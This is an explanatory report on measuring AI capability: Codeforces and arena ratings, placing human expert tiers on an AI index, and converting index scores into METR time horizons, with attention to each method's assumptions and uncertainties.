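Most published Codeforces ratings for AI models are estimates based on past contests, not ratings earned by an account on the site. Researchers run the model on the contest problems, work out where it would have finished and find the rating that fits that place. *Solvita* (2026) calls its rating a contest-local estimate, not an official account rating.

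OpenAI described its method in unusual detail in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It replayed 12 contests from late 2023 and 2024, mostly at the hardest level, Division 1. The model could submit ten programs for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed. For each solved problem, OpenAI gave the model the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts. Scoring by actual speed would have given models a big advantage because they can work on all the problems at once. OpenAI then found the rating that made the model's finishing places most likely.

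Other laboratories make different choices. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 40 contests from Divisions 1 and 2, allowed up to eight submissions per problem, and accounted for expected penalties. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think used 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, left out easy ones (difficulty 1500 or less), and gave the model a single attempt.

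These choices can matter more than the difference between two models. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models on contests from 2025, changing one factor at a time:

| What changed | Largest change in one model's rating |
|---|---|
| Failed programs submitted before the successful one instead of after it | 394 points |
| Contests from a different division | 1,122 points |
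| A repeat run on the same eight contests | 349 points |

DeepSeek v3.1 had an average rating of 2070 in Codeforces Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, the easiest. On a true Elo scale the two ratings should agree. They probably differ because strong contestants solve nearly every problem in an easy round, so speed and failed attempts decide the rankings. Zheng and colleagues used only two contests per division, so chance may also have contributed. In a single Division 1 contest, the same model's rating differed by 1,348 points between two runs because it solved one problem in one run and none in the other. Zheng and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek first published a rating of 2029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later published 1530 for the same version.

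A deeper limitation is that the problems that are hard for models aren't always the ones that are hard for people. A problem's rating on Codeforces is the contestant rating that gives a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. OpenAI put an early version of its o3 model at 2724. At that rating, the rating formula gives a 98% chance on a problem rated 2000 and a 27% chance on one rated 2900. But o3 solved one 2000-rated problem in only 1 of 1,162 tries, and one 2900-rated problem in 690 of 1,162. With ten submissions, it would almost always fail the easier problem and almost always solve the harder one. The overall rating can still predict o3's place in a typical contest, but it is a poor predictor of which problems o3 can solve.

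### From GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Deep Think

OpenAI's ratings show how quickly models rose through the human range, and how much of a rating can come from the way a model is used:

| System | Codeforces rating | Share of human competitors below it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi (o1 with extra training on programming) | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
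| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8% |

The three o1-ioi rows span 407 points and differ only in how the system chose which programs to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and scored 213 points under the limit of 50 submissions. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. A Codeforces rating therefore applies to a model with a particular computing budget and method of choosing answers.

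The last step in the table, from 2214 to 2724, is larger than the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview, but it raised the percentile by less than 2 points, compared with 51 for the earlier step. Percentiles rank a model against people, but they flatten out at the top, as benchmark scores do.

In February 2026 Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the model had a Codeforces rating of 3455. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *GrandCode* that this corresponds to eighth place among people, though the model was tested on past problems and not in a live contest.

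### Live contests in 2026

In a live contest, the model can't have seen the problems in training, and it has the same time limit as the human contestants. Li and colleagues entered their system, GrandCode, in three Codeforces rounds in March 2026, and it came first in each. It finished all the problems in 51 minutes in a 2-hour round, 1 hour 41 minutes in a 2.5-hour round, and 57 minutes in a 2.25-hour round.

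The third win is the best evidence that the system can beat the strongest people on the site, because that round combined both divisions. The other two rounds were in Division 2, which is for lower-rated contestants. Li and colleagues held back the full set of programs until the human contestants had nearly finished, because Codeforces removes accounts that it suspects of using AI. In the first round, the delay lowered GrandCode's score from 9,269 to 8,334.

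Codeforces has banned AI tools during contests since September 2024, but it can't verify that contestants comply, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). If many contestants secretly use AI, a model's place among them is harder to interpret as a comparison with unaided humans. The effect on ratings isn't obvious, since contestants who rely on AI without comparable skill of their own tend to lose rating points.

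Supervised contests don't have this problem, and AI systems won two of them in the summer of 2026. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an OpenAI system competed in an exhibition match against 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

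An Nvidia system entered that year's IOI under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. Two years earlier, o1-ioi had finished in the 49th percentile.

### Ratings above the best human

A system that always comes first doesn't have a definite Codeforces rating. Codeforces calculates expected place as one plus the expected number of people ahead, so only an infinite rating gives an expected place of exactly 1. Zheng and colleagues' formula leaves out the "one plus", so first place corresponds to an expected 1 person ahead. The resulting rating is finite only because of this convention.

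To see how much the convention matters, imagine a contest among the ten highest-rated people on a recent Codeforces leaderboard, whose ratings ran from 3345 to 3792. A system wins, and someone has to decide how many people should have been expected to finish ahead of it:

| Expected number of people ahead of the winner | Winner's rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3940 |
| 0.5 | about 4075 |
| 0.1 | about 4370 |
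| 0 | infinite |

The result gives no reason to prefer one row over another. More first places raise the lowest plausible rating, since a system rated 3940 would be unlikely to win ten consecutive contests like this one, but they never set an upper limit.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of human opponents by treating each problem as an opponent. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, did this for a system from Google Research that runs many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro together. They used the same selection of 222 problems as Google DeepMind and took the rating at which the formula expects the number of problems that the system actually solved:

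sum over all 222 problems of 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − rating) / 400)) = number solved

The system solved 213 problems, for a rating of 3918. When it could run its programs and learn from the results, it solved 218 and its rating rose to 4263, about 470 points above the best human on that leaderboard. The five extra problems added 345 points, an average of 69 each. Near a rating of 2400, where the set has many problems of suitable difficulty, one more solved problem would add only about 9 points, judging by the spread of difficulties that Lin and colleagues published.

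The difficulties of the hardest problems in the set are also uncertain. They are estimates from the website clist.by, not Codeforces' own problem ratings, and they go up to 4599. A person rated 3792 would have less than a 1% chance of solving a problem that hard, so there are hardly any human results to help determine whether its difficulty is 4599 or 4300. The formula also ignores time, although a problem's difficulty is meant to reflect how often people solve it during a contest. Lin and colleagues define their number as a performance rating for this set of problems, not as a contestant's rating.

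If a system solved all 222 problems, no finite rating would satisfy the equation. The method in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) would still return a rating, because it starts from an assumed bell curve of ratings and adjusts it to the results. For a perfect score, though, the rating would depend largely on the width of that curve. The ECI also has no maximum, as Epoch AI notes, and a model that saturated all of the index's benchmarks would be equally hard to place.

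At AtCoder, a score of 8,300 against 4,300 doesn't mean that the system was nearly twice as able, because the points depend on how the organisers valued each problem. Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer who had narrowly beaten an OpenAI system at the 2025 finals, used time to describe the system's lead in the open-ended division, which OpenAI's system also won. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict exactly, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Unlike contest points, days are a unit that exists outside the contest.

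### Ratings with no human players

All the contestants on Chatbot Arena and GDPval-AA are AI models, so somebody has to set the scale's zero point by choosing one as a reference and giving it a fixed rating. Chatbot Arena's published code at one time fixed the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, a freely downloadable model from Mistral, at 1114.

Claude Fable 5's rating of 1932 on GDPval-AA is informative only in comparison with another model's rating. If the reference model in that pool is rated 1000, the rating formula predicts that judges would prefer Fable 5's work in 99.5% of comparisons between the two. Direct comparisons can't measure such a lopsided gap well, so the estimate relies on comparisons with models rated in between, as it does for chess engines. The scale also assumes that gaps add up. If judges prefer A to B 76% of the time and B to C 76% of the time, they should prefer A to C 91%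 of the time. Publishers can check this wherever a pool includes all three comparisons.

The mix of requests also affects rating gaps, much as the choice of openings does in chess. Suppose two models answer 80% of requests equally well, so judges are equally likely to pick either, and the better model wins the rest. It wins 60% of the time overall, a lead of 70 points. If harder requests reduced the share of equal answers to 40%, the same model would win 80% of the time and lead by 240 points. A growing lead on a preference scale may therefore mean that the gap in ability has widened or that users are asking harder questions.

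The ratings also depend on the judges' tastes, so replacing the judges can change the ratings even if the models and requests stay the same. A voter who can't check two legal arguments may prefer the better-written one, and a model that learns to write attractively will gain points without getting more answers right.

Human professionals could enter such a pool as contestants, with judges comparing their finished work with the models' work without knowing which is which. The pool would then have a human anchor, as chess had when people could still beat engines. The anchor would be useful only while judges sometimes preferred the human's work.

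## Placing human expert levels on an AI index

People can also be placed on a stitched index without competing against a model. Many benchmarks include human scores because their makers had crowd workers or specialists take the test. If a group has scores on several benchmarks, the ECI formula can estimate its ability the same way it estimates a model's.

### People as test-takers

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to place human expert levels on an AI index. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into tiers and entered each tier in Ho and colleagues' data as if it were another model. The tiers are Average Humans (crowd workers and other non-specialists), Skilled Generalists (people with an advanced education in another subject), Domain Experts (specialists in the subject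 of the test), Top Performers (elite individuals) and Committees (groups whose members vote or work as a team).

The lab then refitted the index without eight benchmarks that are easy for people, for reasons explained below:

| Tier | Position | When the trend in top models reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
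| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | – |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54 on this scale, level with the Domain Experts, and GPT-5 scores 2.81. Both scores differ from those of Ho and colleagues because WinoGrande, which set the zero point of their scale, is one of the eight dropped benchmarks.

The human positions are much less certain than they appear in the table. Most tiers had only two to four scores, and Epoch AI won't publish a number for a model with fewer than four. The Top Performer tier had two scores, both 90%. One came from the best player on GeoBench, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

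The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for passing the Top Performer tier, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about where that tier belongs on the index. The dates in the table imply that models gain about 0.8 units a year, so an error of 0.35 in the tier's position would move the crossing by about five months, or half the width of the interval.

### Why one line can't order people and models

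Under the ECI formula, if one test-taker is expected to outscore another on one benchmark, it is expected to do so on all the others. This is roughly true among models, but people often outscore models on some benchmarks and score lower on others.

Crowd workers scored 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. With Epoch AI's slope and difficulty for that benchmark, that score corresponds to an ECI of about 151, just above GPT-5. Graduates in science and engineering scored 98%, which corresponds to about 164, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

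Results on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, are very different. People who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 22%, while guessing earns 25%. A score at the level of guessing sets no lower limit on ability, so by this exam they could rank below almost any model. The lab's data count both groups as educated non-specialists, and no single number can describe them both.

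When the lab kept all the benchmarks, Average Humans ranked above both Skilled Generalists and Domain Experts because the groups had taken different tests. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests that models used to find hard, so the formula converted their high scores into a high rating. Specialists had mostly taken hard science exams and got middling scores. The lab then filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that educated groups would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above Average Humans, whose rating was still too high, probably because no average people had taken the hardest tests.

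The lab's main analysis therefore dropped ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. This restores a sensible order among the human groups by removing tests on which people do especially well, so any claim that models have passed Domain Experts applies only to technical and scientific tests, as the lab acknowledges. One reader objected that such claims can't be right in the ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and done worse than leading models, which is a narrower claim than the tier names suggest.

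### Four axes instead of one

In late August 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four. The new formula is

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ( a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − difficulty )

The floor is the score from guessing. The four θ values are the test-taker's abilities, and the four a values are weights for how much the benchmark draws on each. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, since only the weighted sum counts. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit didn't converge.

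The data contain nine human tiers, from the Average Human to the Committee of Domain Experts, including two for high-school students. But only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks hold a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Very different combinations of abilities and weights can explain so few scores equally well. Repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes, so the lab added two assumptions:

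- Human tiers have a fixed order on every axis. Domain Experts can't rank below Skilled Generalists, and no committee can rank below its own members. The size of the gaps is left open.
- Each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before it, and more so after a longer wait. The data can override this.

The runs still split between two sets of axes with the human ordering alone, but they agreed on one set with the assumption about model families as well. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores far better than a single index did. Of the two assumptions, only the one about model families improved this accuracy.

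The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | Above the Average Human, near the Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, hazardous biology and chemistry | Above all nine tiers | Already passed |
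| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval (long tasks) | Reaching the Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | Below the human tiers | None |

The human lead on Legacy QA is probably meaningless because the benchmarks that define Legacy QA most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, which are now obsolete.

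Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently and explained the scores just as well. In those runs the tiers were on average 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 higher on Fluid Intelligence. For comparison, the lab generally excluded a model from its forecasts if the uncertainty about its ability was more than 0.33 units. In the four runs, models soon pass every human tier on agentic work but are still below the average person on puzzles. The dates when models pass the human tiers move by months to years. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the main forecast has a 60% chance of being right, because the number of runs that end up at each solution can depend on where they started.

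The human data on two of the axes are also very sparse. None of the human scores come from the three benchmarks that define Agentic Capabilities. On Fluid Intelligence, Domain Experts have no scores on the three defining puzzle sets. Their estimated level depends on the assumption that they are at least as good as Skilled Generalists, and on their science scores, to the extent that puzzle skill contributes to those. The forecast that models will match experts at puzzles in spring 2027 therefore uses no puzzle scores from experts.

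### What passing the experts means

The science axis has much better human data, and models are clearly ahead on it. On GPQA Diamond, specialists scored 81% and the best model 95%. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, specialists scored 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry, compared with 88% and 81% for the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models were mostly below the expert baselines on public biology tests in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them.

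These tests reward breadth, and specialists are strong in only a few areas. Suppose a chemistry exam covers ten equally large subfields, and each specialist scores 90% in two of them and 40% in the other eight, for a total of 50%. A model that scores 70% in every subfield would beat each specialist overall but lose to each of them in their own subfields. Five specialists who together covered all ten subfields would score 90% as a team.

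The lab draws a similar conclusion from its results. Every model since 2023 scores above the human baselines on the science axis, which the lab thinks reflects recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out that WMDP also concentrates on theory.

The expert score depends on who took the test and how its makers chose the questions. PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points below GPQA's original experts. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, because GPQA's makers built the Diamond set from questions that their own experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. This raises the original experts' score and lowers that of the original non-experts, which may be why the non-experts did worse than chance. The two expert scores are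 0.6 apart in log-odds, which corresponds to 3 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 8 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The choice between them could therefore move "expert level" by more than the gap between most leading models.

A single expert line also becomes less useful as more of a test's tasks stop being informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to biology tests of this kind. They found that many tasks no longer provided information about models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. An expert average over the whole test mixes the two kinds of task.

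### Scales with levels defined by people

Another approach is to define the levels in human terms before testing any model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a system in which a language model rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The ratings run from 0 to 5 and follow written descriptions with example questions. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, although all five were on the research team.

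A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right when no other demand is higher. It doesn't depend on how other models did, so adding new models never changes old scores, whereas refitting the ECI can.

Each level is meant to correspond to a share of the population:

| Level | People who could answer | Knowledge equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost everyone | Elementary school |
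| 2 | 1 in 10 | Middle school |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | High school |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | Undergraduate |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | Graduate |

Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. By this rule, it answers half the questions correctly when they are at a level that about one person in 2,000 can handle.

Each step divides the number of capable people by ten, but equal steps in rarity aren't necessarily equal steps in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, as IQ scores assume, the three steps from level 2 to level 5 are equal to about 16, 11 and 9 IQ points.

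Zhou and colleagues go further and call ADeLe a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They say this means that halving the demand doubles the log-odds of success. This can't be literally true, because when demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50% and the log-odds are zero. Doubling zero gives zero, so a question half as demanding would be no easier. They also concede that the written descriptions only rank cases.

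Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested whether one level really means a factor of ten. They took school and reasoning tests with published human results and asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question. They then measured how fast the estimated success rate fell as the ADeLe level rose:

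| Scale | Factor per level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension, spatial reasoning | about 1 |

By these figures, one step in Volume counts about as much as two steps in Knowledge, and a step in Comprehension counts for almost nothing. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science would correspond to about one person in 220 instead of one in 2,000.

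The exact factors are not very reliable because they depend on language models' estimates. Romero and colleagues tested the models' estimates by asking them to predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup. The typical error was only 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results, so the models' adjustments made the predictions worse on that test. Nobody has results for the whole world's population to check the factors against. Still, only very large errors could explain the difference between factors of 1 and 32, so levels on different ADeLe scales probably aren't interchangeable.

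The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes its levels of AI capability in words. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* sets out nine scales, including language, creativity and social interaction. On each, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. Experts provide the ratings where no good test exists.

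The OECD separates its levels by clear qualitative differences, not by equal steps. On the language scale, typical tasks go from keyword search at level 1 to parsing grammar at level 2 and scoring essays at level 3. These descriptions don't show whether the move from 1 to 2 is larger than the move from 2 to 3. Even the order can be unclear for a particular system. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot pet AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT has the better memory and only AIBO has a body. It also rated language models at level 3 for solving problems described in everyday language but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. The scales also differ in their human reference point, with some comparing AI with average people and others with experts. All the ratings date from November 2024, so they aren't a guide to current models.

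In 2026 the OECD turned the levels into an "AI Capability Gap index", which compares what occupations require with what AI can do. An index like this has to convert levels into distances. Suppose a job needs level 4 in two areas. One AI system is at levels 2 and 4, and another is at 3 and 3. Both are two levels short in total, but they are equally close to doing the job only if every step between levels is the same size. A gap of zero doesn't depend on the spacing, so it is the safest number to take from such an index.

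### What a human baseline needs

A human anchor is only as good as the study behind it. Some of the scores in the lab's data came from very small or unusual groups:

| Tier and benchmark | Score | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human, VPCT | 100% | Three volunteers |
| Skilled Generalist, MATH Level 5 | 40% | One computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics |
| Domain Expert, BioLP-bench (laboratory protocols) | 38% | People with a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience |
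| Committee of Domain Experts, FrontierMath | 35% | Problems solved by any of several teams, 40 people in all, in four and a half hours with internet access |
| Committee of Domain Experts, PRBench Finance | 80% | How often human experts agreed with one another |

The last one isn't a test score. The lab also changed its labels between its two versions. It labelled the Olympiad medallist a Top Performer in the one-axis version and a Domain Expert in the four-axis version, with 90% in both.

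McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It works as a checklist for any human baseline:

- Who took part: how many people, their exact field and qualifications, and how the researchers recruited them. Fifteen colleagues from one laboratory are not a sample of the profession.
- How motivated they were, including pay and bonuses. People who don't try hard set a low bar, and the model then looks more capable and more dangerous than it is.
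- How much time they had, and how much they used.
- Which tools they could use, such as the internet, specialist software or AI assistants.
- Their scores, with the uncertainty, calculated in the same way as the model's.
- Any differences between their test and the model's, such as a shorter version or only questions from their own field.

Their invented example of good reporting shows how much this costs. Fifteen experts with PhDs each get eight hours, with internet access but no AI, and are paid $200 an hour plus up to $200 for a high score. They score 62% on average, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If this result were used to place experts on the ECI, that interval alone would span about 4 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 11 on one as shallow as WeirdML.

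Companies have been slow to report even the basics. A follow-up to *STREAM*, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), checked three company reports from spring 2025 and found many of the recommended details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three. Better reporting would fix only part of the problem for the ECI. The lab most needs the same people to take tests across the whole range of difficulty, with experts taking the easy ones and average people the hard ones, so that the human tiers overlap with one another and with the models.

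## Converting index points into task length and months of progress

Human experts are hard to place on an index because they rarely take the same tests as models. Comparing them with models by task length is easier, since METR only has to time people on the tasks it gives to models. ECI scores follow METR's time horizons fairly closely, so a formula can convert index points into hours of human work. People also convert the gap between two models into months of progress by dividing it by the number of points the leading models gain per month.

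### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 task set, from early 2026, has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks them down into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research engineering exercises, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. METR gives its human contractors the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Because METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long.

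Apart from the sub-minute actions, only 96 of the tasks have lengths measured this way. For the other 66, METR relies mostly on expert estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks have estimated times more often than short ones.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve that METR fits to each model's results as

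log-odds of success = α − β × log₂( task length )

Here α reflects how good the model is, and β is the log-odds it loses each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon, h, is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so the same curve is also

log-odds of success = β × ( log₂ h − log₂ task length )

This is the ECI formula with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task length as difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from models' scores, while METR assumes that the time humans take to complete a task determines it.

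A model with a two-hour 50% horizon and a β of 0.5, which is about right for recent models, has an 82% chance of success on 15-minute tasks, 62% on one-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 18% on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 18 minutes, a seventh of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a clear drop in the raw results too. Models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

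A horizon doesn't show how often a model will succeed again on a task it has already solved. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a fit in which the horizon for four successes in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one. The four-success horizon would be about ten times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard for a model, and the two horizons would be the same if a model always solved some tasks and never solved others.

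The curve has the same gentle slope if the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Zhao proves that the slope therefore can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a long task, though people also read it that way.

### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues took the models that appeared both in their index and in METR's data, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the horizon. The result, in minutes, is

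horizon = exp( 3.69 × ability − 4.58 )

On the remaining 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85, meaning ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks generally did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average for every model would have.

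The test used only around ten models, 40% of the roughly 26 that Ho and colleagues' index shared with METR's data. They chose these models at random, so the test mostly checked whether the line holds among models of the same period, not whether it holds for stronger ones.

The formula gives the gain in ability that doubles the horizon:

exp( 3.69 × gain ) = 2, so gain = ln 2 / 3.69 = 0.19

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI uses a rounder figure of 5 points per doubling, which it describes as roughly right when the ECI was launched. In ECI points, the formula becomes

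horizon in minutes ≈ 8.2 × 2^( (ECI − 130) / 4.5 )

Small errors on the index become large errors in the time horizon. An error of 0.1 units in ability, or 2.4 ECI points, changes the horizon by 45%, since e^0.369 is 1.45. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, from 151.5 to 158.4, corresponds to horizons of 3.8 to 11 hours.

Ho and colleagues extrapolate to an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and give the matching horizon as 17 weeks. Their formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 working hours. A horizon of 17 weeks corresponds to an ability of 4.5 with 168-hour weeks or 4.1 with 40-hour weeks. METR measures working time, so anyone reporting a horizon in weeks should state how many hours they count as a week.

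### How the conversion did on later models

The formula can be compared with METR's measurements for models on both sides of the period in which Ho and colleagues fitted it:

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 156 | 8 hours | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
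| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 57 hours | at most 27 hours |

The last two rows are the best test of the formula because those models came out after it was fitted. Its estimate was a third too low for one and too high by at least a factor of two for the other. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is within METR's interval, but that interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is so wide that it excludes little. It spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 ECI points, so at this level the index locates a model much more precisely than METR's older tasks did.

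The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 2026 report. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on their new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Press accounts of work-week tasks, such as Faisal's, are consistent with this estimate if the curve has the slope used above, because a model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete about 43% of 40-hour tasks.

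The formula already overstated GPT-5's horizon by a third, which accounts for part of its error for Astra. Starting from GPT-5's measured horizon and using Epoch AI's 5 points per doubling gives 32 hours for Astra, much closer to METR's figure. It is better to convert a score this way, from the nearest model that METR has measured, than to rely on the constant in an old fit. The task sets also differ, which may explain some of the gap.

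#### The forecast for Claude Mythos Preview

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with AECI scores read off Anthropic's charts. The fit to the logarithm of the horizon had an R² above 0.99, and it gave these predictions:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

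METR couldn't confirm the 50% horizons. Its longest task was 30 hours and very few were over 16, so a horizon of 40.3 hours was longer than any task it could test. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with its warning about readings above 16 hours. In August it still listed Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon. The 80% horizons were the better test, as the post noted, because at 2.6 and 5.5 hours they were well within the range of METR's tasks.

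The estimated task length for Opus 4.7 depends heavily on the index used. Its public ECI of 157 gives about 9 hours in Ho and colleagues' formula, about half the 18.8 hours from the AECI. An R² above 0.99 shows that a line closely fits the models used to draw it, but it is much weaker evidence that the line holds for models beyond that range.

Cotra's forecasts show how much a single noisy measurement can sway an expert. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from different tasks.

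The conversion has been more accurate for the rate of progress than for individual models. If ECI rises 15 points a year and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 4.5 to 5 points, horizons double every 3.6 to 4 months. METR's November report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

#### Where equal multiples are not equal steps

The formula also assumes that every doubling of the horizon requires the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. A flexible curve relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty for AI predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability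 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lower ECI anchor, a horizon of about 8 minutes, which is in the middle of the flat stretch. A conversion from this anchor therefore starts with one of the least certain horizons on the scale.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the rescaled abilities in their model were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons. Their own improved horizons were less close. Over the whole task set, METR's method seems to estimate general ability on its tasks and then express it in minutes. This would help to explain why the ECI predicts horizons so well. The prediction may not hold for longer tasks, because the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the current range.

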